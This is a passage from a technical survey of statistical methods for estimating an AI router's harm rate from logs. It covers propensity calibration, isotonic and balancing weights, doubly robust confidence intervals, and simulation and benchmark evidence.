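A constant score has only one level. The covariance between the true propensity and the model's error is 0.00036. Dividing it by 0.46 gives a bias of −0.00078, which is the gap between 0.0029 and 0.0021.

If the covariance is positive, the estimate understates the harm rate, even though a plot comparing scores with observed shares would show perfect calibration. The covariance is positive when the outcome model underpredicts harm most on the prompts that B seldom answered. This seems likely, because the model has the fewest B records to learn from there and may extrapolate from safer prompts.

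The remaining bias can vanish in two ways without a correct outcome model. One is that all prompts with the same score have the same true propensity. Deshpande and Kuleshov call this separability and prove that the weighted estimate converges to the true value when the score is separable and calibrated, though they describe separability as a strong condition in practice. The other is that the outcome model's error doesn't vary with the true propensity among prompts that share a score. For example, if the outcome model underpredicted harm by 0.001 on every prompt, even the constant score of 0.46 would correct the error completely, while the miscalibrated score of 0.50 would leave 8% of it.

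*Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025) splits the mean squared error of a propensity model in a similar way, into the variance of the true propensity among records with the same score and the calibration error. For the constant score of 0.50, the total is 0.0160, of which 0.0144 is variance and 0.0016 is calibration error. Recalibrating to 0.46 removes only the calibration error, a tenth of the total. No adjustment that uses only the score can do better, because it has to assign sensitive and ordinary prompts the same probability.

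### Calibrated weights stay in range

Calibration does prevent absurdly large weights. A calibrated score is the average true propensity of the cases that receive it, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of those propensities, as Deshpande and Kuleshov prove. In the running example, no calibrated score can be below 0.1, so no weight can exceed 10. Exact calibration would have made a weight like the 17,068 in the Kang and Schafer simulation almost impossible.

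But a weight can be in range and still be wrong for its record. With the constant score, every B record has a weight of 1/0.46, or about 2.17. This is the average of the correct weights, which are 10 for the few B records with sensitive prompts and 2 for the rest, so the sensitive prompts get too little weight. In general, a calibrated weight equals the average correct weight among the logged B records with the same calibrated score.

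Diagnostics based on the weights improve when this happens. With 100,000 records, the correct weights have an effective sample size of about 36,000 by the common formula, while the constant weights have 46,000. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proves that isotonic regression, a common calibration method, preserves the mean of the values it pools and never reduces their effective sample size. A rise after calibration is therefore not evidence that the estimate has become more accurate.

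### A better bound is not a smaller error

Deshpande and Kuleshov also state that recalibration improves an upper bound on the error. For the doubly robust estimator, the bound is the outcome model's largest error times the average of |1 − e/ê|, summed over the possible choices, but only B's term matters for "always B".

The running example contradicts this if recalibrating means making the score calibrated in the usual sense. Changing a constant score of 0.50 to the calibrated 0.46 raises the average of |1 − e/ê| from 0.08 to 0.16. The bound therefore doubles from 0.0008 to 0.0016, while the size of the bias falls slightly, from 0.00080 to 0.00078. When prompts with different propensities share a score, this average absolute error is smallest at a kind of median, which here is 0.50, but calibration sets the score to the mean. The proof assumes that the loss is strictly proper, meaning that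 only the true probabilities minimise it, and this absolute error isn't strictly proper.

A bound based on squared errors does improve. The bias is the average of e(1/e − 1/ê)Δ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most

√E[e(1/ê − 1/e)²] × √E[eΔ²].

The first factor measures the error in the weights, and the second measures the error in the outcome model. In both, the multiplier e weights prompts by how often B answered them. At each score level, the first factor depends on ê only through c/ê² − 2/ê, which is smallest when ê = c. Calibration therefore never increases this bound.

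Recalibrating the constant score of 0.50 lowers the bound on the bias from 0.00080 to 0.00079, and the bias is almost as large as the bound both before and after. The constant score of 0.10 happens to give zero bias. Recalibrating it lowers the bound from 0.0054 to 0.0008 but raises the bias to almost 0.0008. Calibration protects against the worst case, but it can increase the bias in a log whose harm pattern is far from that case.

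### Scores in the right order

Calibration works best when a model ranks prompts correctly but gets the probabilities wrong, which is a common fault. Ballinari and Bearth (2024), in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, point out that machine-learning classifiers are generally built to predict the right class and are less good at estimating its probability.

Suppose a classifier scores sensitive prompts at 0.02 and ordinary ones at 0.60, when the true propensities are 0.1 and 0.5. The scores rank the two groups correctly, but both are too extreme, and the doubly robust estimate in the last row of the table is 0.0069, more than twice the true rate.

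Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score that best fits the logged choices in squared error. The usual algorithm sorts the prompts by score and computes the share of prompts that B answered at each distinct score. Whenever a lower score has a higher share than the next one up, it merges the two and uses their combined share, repeating until no such pair is left. In a million interactions, B answered 10,000 of the 100,000 prompts with a score of 0.02 and 450,000 of the 900,000 with a score of 0.60. These shares, 0.1 and 0.5, already increase with the score, so no merging is needed. The recalibrated scores equal the true propensities, and both estimates return to 0.0029.

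If the classifier instead gave sensitive prompts 0.3 and ordinary ones 0.2, the shares would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 as the score rose. Isotonic regression would merge them, and every prompt would get 0.46 again. A method that doesn't require the shares to rise with the score, such as sorting the scores into bins and using each bin's share, would recover 0.1 and 0.5. But the analyst has to choose the bins, and with many distinct scores a poor choice can blur real differences or fit noise.

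### Calibrating the inverse

Ordinary measures of calibration don't reflect the extra damage that errors in small propensities do. van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, compare two measures:

ordinary calibration error = E[(c − ê)²]

chi-squared calibration error = E[(c/ê − 1)²]

Ordinary calibration error and chi-squared error are both zero for an exactly calibrated score, so the difference between them matters only when calibration is approximate, as it always is with a finite log. For the overconfident classifier, the ordinary calibration error is 0.0096, and 93% of it comes from ordinary prompts, where the classifier gives a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.50. The chi-squared error is 1.625, and 98% of it comes from sensitive prompts, where the classifier gives 0.02 instead of 0.10 and so makes each weight five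 times too large. An analyst who chose a calibration method by its ordinary calibration error would mostly be judging it on prompts that hardly affect the estimate.

The chi-squared error is also zero for the constant score of 0.46. Like the ordinary measure, it compares only averages at each score level, so it can't detect differences within a level.

### Isotonic calibrated weighting

Van der Laan and colleagues propose a method that targets the inverse directly. For "always B", it works as follows.

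1. Divide the log into several parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, fit a propensity model on the other folds, and use it to score the prompts in the fold left out.
3. Pool these scores from the whole log, and run one isotonic regression to predict whether B answered.
4. Find the smallest calibrated score among the prompts that B answered, and raise any smaller score to that value.
5. Take the inverse of each calibrated score as the weight.

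They derive the weights by looking for the non-increasing function θ of the score that minimises

Σᵢ [1(aᵢ = B) θ(êᵢ)² − 2θ(êᵢ)],

where the first term counts only prompts that B answered. In large samples, this is the same as minimising the squared distance between the weights used and the correct weights among B's records, although nobody knows the correct weights. The solution turns out to be one divided by the ordinary isotonic fit, so standard software can compute it. At each level, one method settles on B's share and the other on its inverse.

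As a result, the weights at each score add up to the number of prompts with that score. If 1,000 prompts share a calibrated score of 0.1 and B answered 100 of them, each of those 100 records has a weight of 10, so together they represent all 1,000 prompts.

The fourth step deals with a weakness of isotonic regression at the lowest scores. If A answered all the prompts with those scores, their calibrated score is zero, and any B record there would get infinite weight. This does no harm when the calibration is applied to the same records it was fitted on, since the only records with a score of zero are A's, which have no weight under "always B". But when analysts fit the calibration on one part of the log and apply it to another, as Ballinari and Bearth do, a B record can get a calibrated score of zero. Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by using all the records in the third step. The theory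 still holds, because increasing functions of a single score form a simple enough class to keep overfitting under control.

Their first theorem is that the chi-squared calibration error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of records. With eight times as many records, the bound on the squared error falls to a quarter, and the typical relative error falls to about half. The rate doesn't depend on how many features describe a prompt or how smoothly the propensity varies with them, because the regression has only one input, the score. The theorem also holds when B's share doesn't increase with the score, but the method then merges levels, so the result is calibrated but coarser. Klaassen and colleagues obtain the same rate for ordinary isotonic calibration by assuming that B's share increases with the score.

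The theorem has four conditions:

- The original scores are bounded, which is automatic for probabilities.
- There is overlap, in the strong sense that neither the true weights nor the calibrated ones can grow without limit.
- The number of A's records with scores below every B record grows no faster than n^(1/3).
- B's share, as a function of the score, doesn't oscillate without limit.

Overlap is the assumption most likely to fail in a safety setting, for example when a filter with a fixed threshold never sends some prompts to B. If the scores rank those prompts lowest, the fourth step gives them a finite weight, but there are no B records to apply it to, so the doubly robust estimate relies on the uncorrected outcome model for those prompts. An operator can check for this by counting the prompts whose calibrated score was zero before the adjustment.

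A second theorem shows that the mean squared error of the calibrated weights is within order n^(−2/3) of the lowest that any non-increasing function of the original scores could achieve. Plain inversion and clipping are both such functions, so in large samples calibration should do about as well as either, or better. But if the scores are constant or in the wrong order, even the best such function can be poor. In the running example, the squared error of the weights, E[e(1/ê − 1/e)²], is 0.640 for the constant score of 0.50 and 0.626 after calibration, and more data will not reduce it further.

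### Platt scaling and its relatives

Isotonic regression can fit noise when the log is small, so analysts often use a curve with a few parameters instead. The best known is Platt scaling, which replaces a score p with

1 / (1 + exp(βp + α)),

choosing α and β to fit the logged choices. Van der Laan and colleagues' guarantees have no equivalent here, because the true relation between the scores and B's share may not follow this curve.

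When the input is a probability, the curve can distort scores that were already correct. Ballinari and Bearth point out that no choice of α and β leaves every score unchanged. Suppose that almost all prompts have correct scores of 0.1 or 0.5, and the fitted curve passes through both. A rare third group with a correct score of 0.01 would come out at about 0.06, so its weight would fall from 100 to about 16. No score could come out below 0.06. The weights would look stable, but the estimate would rely on the outcome model in the group where B had answered least often.

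Platt scaling can leave correct scores unchanged if it is applied to the log-odds of the score, log(p/(1 − p)). *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports that this change largely fixed the method's poor results on a perfect base model. Beta scaling, which fits separate coefficients to log p and log(1 − p), can also leave correct scores unchanged. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, which moves scores either all towards 0.5 or all away from it. It couldn't completely repair the overconfident classifier, because the adjustment that changes 0.02 to 0.10 changes 0.60 only to about 0.56.

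Venn–Abers calibration keeps the flexibility of isotonic regression but avoids propensities of zero. It fits the regression twice for each new record, once as if B had answered and once as if A had, then combines the two results into one propensity. The combined propensity is above zero because one of the fits always includes a B answer at the record's original score.

All these methods use only the score, so none of them can separate prompts that the original model failed to tell apart.

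### Calibration within subgroups

If the log records which prompts are sensitive, an operator can require the score to be calibrated separately on sensitive and ordinary prompts. The constant score of 0.46 fails this requirement because B answered only 10% of sensitive prompts. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea, known as multicalibration, to importance weights and large collections of overlapping subgroups. Its algorithm divides the data into cells and gives each cell one weight. Within each cell, that weight is approximately correct on average for the members of every listed subgroup.

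The weaker requirement that weights be right on average over each whole subgroup is not enough. Errors within a subgroup can cancel, so weights can meet this requirement and still be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor where accuracy matters.

For a harm-rate estimate, subgroup calibration removes the bias from any outcome-model error that is constant within each listed subgroup, or is a sum of such errors. In the running example, the model's error depends only on whether a prompt is sensitive, so listing the sensitive prompts as a subgroup is enough. An analyst can also apply multicalibration to the outcome model. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, such predictors often matched or beat propensity weighting when the target population differed from the one in the data.

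In general, no efficient algorithm can get the weight right for every individual record. Gopalan and colleagues prove this with a cryptographic example in which an efficient algorithm can't distinguish data whose correct weights are all 1 from data whose correct weights are enormous. Any practical guarantee must therefore be limited to specified subgroups, and those subgroups must be identifiable from the log.

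### Balancing the covariates

Another family of methods skips calibration by score and makes the weighted records resemble the whole traffic. Tan's calibrated estimation belongs to it. For each chosen feature f of a prompt, the fitted propensities must satisfy

(1/n) Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = B) f(xᵢ) / ê(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ).

If the only feature is a constant, the solution is 0.46 for every prompt. Adding an indicator for sensitive prompts forces the weights of B's sensitive records to add up to the number of sensitive prompts, and the solution becomes the correct 0.1 and 0.5. Maximum likelihood instead makes the scores add up to the number of B's answers, which doesn't ensure that the weights add up to the number of prompts.

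Balance removes the bias from any outcome-model error that is a linear combination of the balanced features. Propensity calibration does the same for errors that depend only on the score. An operator who expects the outcome model to be wrong about sensitive prompts would therefore do better to balance on sensitivity than to calibrate a score that may ignore it. The balance equation can also be used to check any set of weights. For example, with the constant score, the weights on B's sensitive records in a million interactions sum to about 21,700 instead of 100,000.

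Tan proves that his method, unlike maximum likelihood, also controls the mean squared relative error of the propensities when the logistic model is wrong. The bias of inverse propensity weighting is at most the root mean squared relative error times the square root of the harm rate. This bound is loose for rare harms. With a root mean squared relative error of 10% and a harm rate of 0.0029, the bound is 0.0054, almost twice the harm rate.

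The equations may also have no solution, especially with many features and few records. In some of Tan's simulated settings, the fitting procedure failed to converge in 30% to 99% of samples. Adding a penalty on the coefficients solves this by allowing a small imbalance in each feature, which reintroduces some bias.

This sense of "calibration" comes from survey statistics, where Tan traces the idea to 1991 and the term is still used. *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) applies it to weights that adjust a non-random sample, and combines them with an outcome regression so that the estimate is consistent if either model is right. *How should we estimate inverse probability weights* has a similar goal to Tan's and minimises an upper bound on the relative error of the weights.

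Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2020), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*, achieve balance without estimating propensities. They build two sets from the logged prompts, one pairing each prompt with the logging policy's choice and the other pairing it with the choice the target policy would make. They then train a classifier to tell the sets apart and use its odds that a pair came from the target set as the importance weight. In the running example, the target set contains 100,000 sensitive prompts answered by B and the logged set contains 10,000, so the odds are 10 to 1, which is the correct weight. If the classifier can't use sensitivity, the odds are 1,000,000 to 460,000 for every prompt, and the weight is 2.17 again. The method needs only examples of what each policy would choose, which helps when the logging policy is a set of ad hoc rules or when it is hard to assign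 a probability to the choice. Sondhi and colleagues caution that if the classifier is misspecified, bias will remain even in large samples.

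## When confidence intervals are valid in large samples

An estimate can converge on the true harm rate while its 95% confidence interval contains that rate less and less often. Convergence only requires the bias to shrink to zero, but coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate, also depends on how fast the bias shrinks. The interval extends a fixed number of standard errors either side of the estimate, and the standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/2), where n is the number of records. If the bias shrinks more slowly than that, then with enough records the interval misses the true rate in almost every sample.

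### One correct model is not enough

Suppose the operator's propensity for B on sensitive prompts is 0.2, twice the true value, and stays at 0.2 however large the log grows. With 100,000 records, the outcome model underpredicts harm on sensitive prompts by 0.01, but this error falls in proportion to n^(-1/4). Because the outcome model converges, double robustness guarantees that the estimate does too.

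| Records | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0024 | −0.00050 | 0.00026 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0026 | −0.00028 | 0.00008 | 7% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0027 | −0.00016 | 0.00003 | under 0.01% |

The estimate gets closer to the true rate of 0.0029 in every row. But a tenfold increase in records cuts the bias by 44% and the standard error by 68%, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true rate.

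The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the bias multiplies the root mean squared error of the weights by that of the outcome model. The usual condition for valid intervals, known as the product-rate condition, is that both errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than n^(-1/2). The product shrinks fast enough if both errors shrink as n^(-0.3), which gives n^(-0.6), but not if both shrink as n^(-0.2), which gives n^(-0.4). One error can shrink slowly if the other shrinks quickly enough. For example, errors that shrink as n^(-0.15) and n^(-0.4) have a product that shrinks as n^(-0.55), which meets the condition.

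Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the bias is negligible in a particular log. If the worst-case bias shrinks at the rate n^(-0.6), collecting 100 times as many records reduces its ratio to the standard error by only 37%.

An operator whose router saved its exact probabilities doesn't have this problem. The weights have no error, so the product of the two errors is zero even if the outcome model is poor. A simple parametric outcome model with the right form partly avoids the problem too. Its error shrinks as n^(-1/2), so pairing it with a wrong propensity adds noise about as large as the standard error. A corrected standard error can include that noise, but the usual formula omits it.

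When the two models are fitted with flexible machine learning, one good model is generally enough for the estimate to converge to the truth, but not for confidence intervals to have their stated coverage. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) study a stronger property, doubly robust asymptotic linearity, in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*. An estimator with this property behaves in large samples like an average of independent terms centred on the truth, even if one of the two models is wrong. Ordinary confidence intervals based on the normal distribution can then be valid.

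### Calibrating both models

*Doubly robust inference via calibration* (van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone, 2024) shows that calibration can provide this property if it is applied to both the outcome model and the weights. For "always B", the method works as follows.

1. Score each fold of the log with an outcome model and a propensity model fitted on the other folds.
2. Pool the harm predictions for the prompts B answered, and run an isotonic regression of actual harm on predicted harm.
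3. Pool the propensity scores for all prompts, calibrate them with the isotonic method for weights, and take the inverse.
4. Put the calibrated predictions and weights into the ordinary doubly robust formula.

Calibrating the outcome model prevents lasting bias from weight errors that depend only on predicted harm, although these errors still add sampling noise. This works because the prediction errors sum to zero among B's records with the same calibrated prediction, and multiplying them all by the same wrong weight leaves the sum at zero. Calibrated weights similarly remove the bias from outcome-model errors that depend only on the propensity score.

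The running example shows why calibrating the propensities alone isn't enough. The table gives average estimates in a large log, where the true rate is 0.0029.

| Predicted harm (sensitive, ordinary) | Propensity (sensitive, ordinary) | No calibration | Propensities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.1% | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 |
| 0.14%, 0.14% | 0.02, 0.60 | 0.0104 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
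| 0.14%, 0.14% | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

In the top row, the propensities are calibrated, so recalibrating them changes nothing. The outcome model ranks the prompts correctly but predicts too little harm, and isotonic regression raises its prediction from 1% to 2%, the rate in B's records. In the bottom row, neither model separates sensitive from ordinary prompts, so calibrating their scores cannot help.

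In their paper on isotonic weights, van der Laan and colleagues prove that intervals are valid when only the weights are calibrated, but they still assume a version of the product-rate condition. Their version is easier to meet because it counts only the weight error that remains after the best monotone adjustment of the scores. They also assume that the outcome model's error shrinks faster than n^(-1/6). This is because isotonic calibration can add an error of order n^(-1/3) to the weights, and the product of the two errors must shrink faster than n^(-1/2).

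### The theorem and its extra assumption

When both models are calibrated, the main theorem of van der Laan and colleagues requires only one model's error to shrink faster than n^(-1/4). The other model may converge arbitrarily slowly or converge to a wrong limit.

| Better model's error | Other model's error | Product | Product-rate condition | Calibrated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(-0.3) | n^(-0.3) | n^(-0.6) | met | met |
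| n^(-0.3) | n^(-0.1) | n^(-0.4) | not met | met |
| n^(-0.4) | does not shrink | n^(-0.4) | not met | met |
| n^(-0.2) | n^(-0.2) | n^(-0.4) | not met | not met |

The difference can be large when prompts have many features. With d features, a good general-purpose method learns a function of smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) at the rate n^(-β/(2β+d)). If there are ten features and the propensity has smoothness 1, the product-rate condition requires the harm probability to have smoothness above 25, while the calibrated condition requires only smoothness above 5. Isotonic calibration preserves this advantage because its own error shrinks at the rate n^(-1/3), which is faster than n^(-1/4).

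In exchange, the theorem assumes partial orthogonality. If the outcome model is the good one, this means roughly that, given the predicted harm, the true harm probability adds little information about the weight error, and that this information fades as the predictions approach the truth.

For example, suppose that among prompts with a predicted harm of 1%, half have a true risk of 1.1% and half 0.9%. If the weights are much too small for the riskier half and correct for the other, the estimate is too low. With a better outcome model, the prompts predicted at 1% might have true risks of 1.01% and 0.99%. If the gap in weight error stays the same, the bias falls only in proportion to the outcome model's error, and an error of n^(-0.3) shrinks too slowly. If the gap in weight error narrows along with the gap in risk, the bias falls with the square of the outcome model's error. The theorem's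 threshold is n^(-1/4) because the square of any error that shrinks faster than this shrinks faster than n^(-1/2).

The assumption holds if the average weight error changes gradually with both the predicted and true probabilities of harm. An operator can't check this directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. This condition seems most doubtful when both models miss the same feature of a prompt, since their errors will then tend to occur together.

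The theorem also assumes bounded weights, so it needs overlap like the rest of the theory.

### The bootstrap interval

If both models converge to the correct answer, the standard error formula is valid with the calibrated predictions and weights. If one converges to a wrong answer, the formula leaves out some of the variation, and the operator usually doesn't know which case applies. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap, which estimates the sampling error by drawing records from the log with replacement. For each resampled log, the operator keeps the original outcome and propensity models, refits only the two isotonic regressions, and recomputes the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of these estimates over many resamples, and the 95% interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

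This takes little compute, because isotonic regression is much faster than refitting the original models. Under the theorem's conditions and some technical ones, coverage approaches 95% as the log grows if either of the two models is good. But if harm is so rare that the log contains no harmful sensitive answers from B, the bootstrap resamples won't contain any either, and the interval will be too narrow.

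If one model converges to a wrong answer, coverage still approaches 95% as the log grows, for any fixed pattern of traffic and harm. But for some very similar patterns, the log may have to be arbitrarily large before coverage is close to 95%. This problem grows with the wrong model's error, so van der Laan and colleagues still recommend estimating both models as well as possible.

### Coverage in the benchmarks

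Van der Laan and colleagues ran simulations with 250 to 10,000 records in which they deliberately got one model wrong. In these, the calibrated estimator had lower bias and better coverage than the standard doubly robust estimator. Intervals without the correction for a wrong model were too narrow or too wide, depending on which model was wrong. In another simulation, the outcome was easy to learn, but the propensity became harder to learn as the number of features rose from 1 to 16. With 10,000 records, the standard estimator's coverage fell sharply as features were added, while the calibrated estimator's stayed closer to 95%.

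They also used benchmarks that combine real covariates with simulated outcomes, so the true effect is known. The target was an average treatment effect, which in this setting would be the difference between two harm rates. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals and the root mean squared error, scaled by the average size of the effect.

| Benchmark | Coverage, standard | Coverage, calibrated | Error, standard | Error, calibrated |
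|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC-2017, setting 18 | 21% | 71% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| ACIC-2017, setting 20 | 29% | 89% | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| ACIC-2017, setting 22 | 40% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| ACIC-2017, setting 24 | 30% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ACIC-2018, 10,000 records | 63% | 73% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| IHDP | 58% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Lalonde CPS | 14% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Lalonde PSID | 48% | 83% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
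| Twins | 96% | 96% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Calibration raised coverage in seven of the nine rows, often by a lot, but only the Twins intervals reached 95%, and they had already reached it without calibration. Most of these logs have between 670 and 16,000 records, so we can evidently infer little about logs of that size from a guarantee about the large-sample limit.

On the two Lalonde data sets, calibration reduced the bias but increased the total error, so the estimates must have become more variable. Overlap is thin in these data sets. In Lalonde CPS, only about 1% of the records received the treatment. The standard estimator also clipped its propensities at a minimum of up to 0.05, while the calibrated one did not clip them, so some of the gain in coverage may come from removing the clipping rather than from calibration.

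The benchmarks also don't show how much calibrating the outcome model contributed. The earlier method that calibrates only the weights had coverage of 79% to 95% in the same four ACIC-2017 settings, though with a somewhat different set-up.

### What no estimator can guarantee

Could a cleverer estimator avoid the product-rate condition without assuming anything like partial orthogonality? Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, show that for some targets it could not. They suppose that an analyst receives an outcome model and a propensity model from black-box learners, and knows nothing about the true functions except that the models' mean squared errors are at most r and s. In the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimator is then at least of the order

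r × s + 1/n.

The usual first-order corrections, such as the doubly robust estimator, achieve this order. The r × s term is the square of the product in the product-rate condition, and the 1/n term is ordinary sampling variance.

The running example illustrates why. Suppose that prompts come in millions of small types, a tenth of them sensitive, and that neither model can identify the sensitive ones. If the log rarely contains two prompts of the same type, it shows only that B answered 46% of prompts and that 0.065% of all prompts ended in a harmful answer from B. Those figures are consistent with the true harm rate of 0.0029, but they fit equally well a world in which every type has a propensity of 0.46 and a harm rate of 0.0014. No calculation on the log can distinguish the two. In their proof, Balakrishnan and colleagues likewise construct sets of possibilities that agree with the supplied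 models and produce almost indistinguishable data, but have different answers.

Their causal result is for the average covariance between choice and outcome within a context, not for a harm rate. *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that doubly robust estimators are optimal in this sense for average treatment effects, including weighted versions used in policy evaluation. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the theory to a general class of averages of an unknown function, which includes the harm rate of a fixed target policy.

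These limits don't contradict the theorem about calibrating both models, because partial orthogonality is an assumption about structure. It rules out some of the cases that make the worst case so bad, those where the two models' errors are too closely aligned. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that any real improvement on the standard estimator needs some such assumption. If partial orthogonality fails, calibration still does little harm in large samples, because the worst-case bound on the bias is, apart from smaller terms, no larger than before and usually smaller. But the operator again needs something like the product-rate condition.

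An estimator that is optimal in the worst case can still be improved on in other cases. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, construct estimators that also estimate and remove part of the remaining bias. For two of the three targets that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied, these are never appreciably worse than double machine learning estimators in large samples and are sometimes better. For the third, the covariance, neither kind dominates. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) finds a similar split in a model where the choice adds a constant amount to the outcome. The standard estimator is rate-optimal when the choice is between two options, but other procedures can do better when the choice is a quantity with independent, non-Gaussian noise.

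Liu and colleagues also describe tests that can reject the product-rate condition for targets such as average treatment effects. A rejection is evidence that the conditions for a standard interval don't hold. No test can detect every violation, even with unlimited data, so a pass is not evidence that the conditions hold.

### Why estimated propensities can beat the true ones

When the model of the logging policy is correct, estimated propensities can give a more precise harm rate than the true ones because they correct for chance variation in how many prompts B answers. Suppose a log has 10,000 sensitive prompts. B should answer about 1,000 of them, but by chance it answers 1,050 and causes harm in 21. With the true propensity of 0.1, each record has a weight of 10, and the weighted harms total 210. With the observed share of 0.105, each record has a weight of about 9.5, and the total is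 200, exactly 2% of the sensitive prompts.

When the harm is rare, using the observed shares reduces variance only slightly. In the running example, it reduces the variance of the weighting-only estimate by less than 2%, as much as a perfect outcome model would. If the outcome instead occurred on 60% of sensitive prompts and 40% of ordinary ones, the reduction would be 41%.

Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, list several earlier weighting estimators that use estimated logging probabilities, including one by Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021). They propose a doubly robust version called DRUnknown, which fits the logging policy by maximum likelihood and then fits the outcome model to minimise the large-sample variance of the final estimate. The More Robust Doubly Robust estimator also fits the outcome model to minimise variance, but it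 treats the propensities as known. DRUnknown adds a term to the outcome regression to account for estimating them. If the logging model is correct, no doubly robust estimator that uses the same estimated propensities has a lower large-sample variance than DRUnknown. If the outcome model is also correct, the variance is the lowest possible, and knowing the true propensities would not reduce it.

Lee and Paik ran a simulation with a correct logging model and a wrong outcome model. Compared with weighting by the true propensities, weighting by estimated propensities reduced the mean squared error by 11% with 5,000 records and 24% with 10,000, while DRUnknown reduced it by 20% and 32%. On six classification data sets, the gain from estimating the propensities in plain weighting ranged from almost nothing to 39%.

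The advantage can disappear in small samples. In a simulated task with 20 decisions per sequence and only 10 to 40 sequences, estimating the propensities raised the error of plain weighting by 2% to 16%. Compared with weighting by the true propensities, the More Robust Doubly Robust estimator had 1.5 to 2.6 times the error, while DRUnknown still had less error.

A wrong logging model, such as the flat propensity of 0.46, is worse because more data won't correct it. DRUnknown still converges to the true harm rate if its outcome model is right, but Lee and Paik derive its confidence interval only for a correct logging model. An operator who saved the logging probabilities can avoid most of this risk by estimating only a few adjustments to them, such as one for each type of prompt, because the adjusted model then includes the true propensities as a special case.

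### Independent records and a fixed router

Both papers assume independent records from one unchanging process. In van der Laan and colleagues, the records are draws from a single distribution. In Lee and Paik, they are sequences from one logging policy, so a whole conversation can count as one record.

Real logs often contain many conversations from the same user, and a user who gets one harmful answer may be more likely to get another. If each user contributes ten records, and the terms in the estimate have a correlation of 0.1 within a user, the true standard error is 38% larger than the usual formula gives. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true harm rate about 84% of the time. The operator can reduce this problem by resampling whole users in the bootstrap and keeping each user's records in the same fold.

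A router that changes on a fixed schedule is also manageable if the log records which version was running, because the version can be part of the context. If the router instead learns from logged outcomes, for instance by sending B fewer prompts after a run of harmful answers, its later choices depend on earlier harms. The records are then no longer independent, and these theorems don't cover the resulting intervals.

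## Experiments in simulated, medical and recommendation data

The theorems on calibration don't show how much it helps with a few thousand records. Researchers can measure this when they know the true value, usually because they simulated the outcomes. Most of their experiments estimate an average treatment effect, which corresponds to a difference between two harm rates.

### Better propensities, with and without an outcome model

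Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, studied propensity errors in a simulated navigation task. An agent takes 15 steps on a map, each time moving in one of four directions or staying put, and earns a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. The researchers estimated the logging policy with a nearest-neighbour model, which sets each move's probability to its share of the moves recorded in similar situations. They varied the model's accuracy by changing the number of neighbours and training records. An average error of 0.06 in the probability of the logged move could shift the self-normalised weighted estimate by more than 50%.

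The length of the task probably explains much of this. If a propensity of 0.5 were estimated as 0.44 at every step, the final weight would be almost seven times too large, and self-normalising would only partly correct such errors. The 50% is also measured against weighting with the true propensities, so it leaves out the error that remains even when the propensities are exact.

Raghu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean closeness to the true probabilities, which is a stricter standard than propensity calibration. They therefore tested the value of a more accurate propensity model and did not recalibrate an existing score.

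Raghu and colleagues' second experiment used records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, where the logged choice was one of 25 dose combinations of two drugs. They compared the probabilities given by a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model. The true probabilities are unknown, so they used estimates from the nearest neighbours in held-out data as the reference, which favours the nearest-neighbour model. For the sickest patients, the average distance from the reference was 0.43 for the network and 0.20 for the nearest-neighbour model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

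For a fairer test, the researchers split the patients into two groups. They used the treatment decisions in the first group as the target policy and that group's average outcome as the right answer, which they then tried to estimate from the second group's records. They made one split at random. In another split, they put half of the patients who had never received vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in the first group and everyone else in the second. The table gives mean squared errors.

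| Method | Random split | Vasopressor split |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, neural network | 4.04 | 4.65 |
| Weighting, nearest neighbours | 2.48 | 2.04 |
| Doubly robust, neural network | 2.02 | 3.90 |
| Doubly robust, nearest neighbours | 2.04 | 3.90 |
| Outcome model alone | 0.18 | 3.87 |

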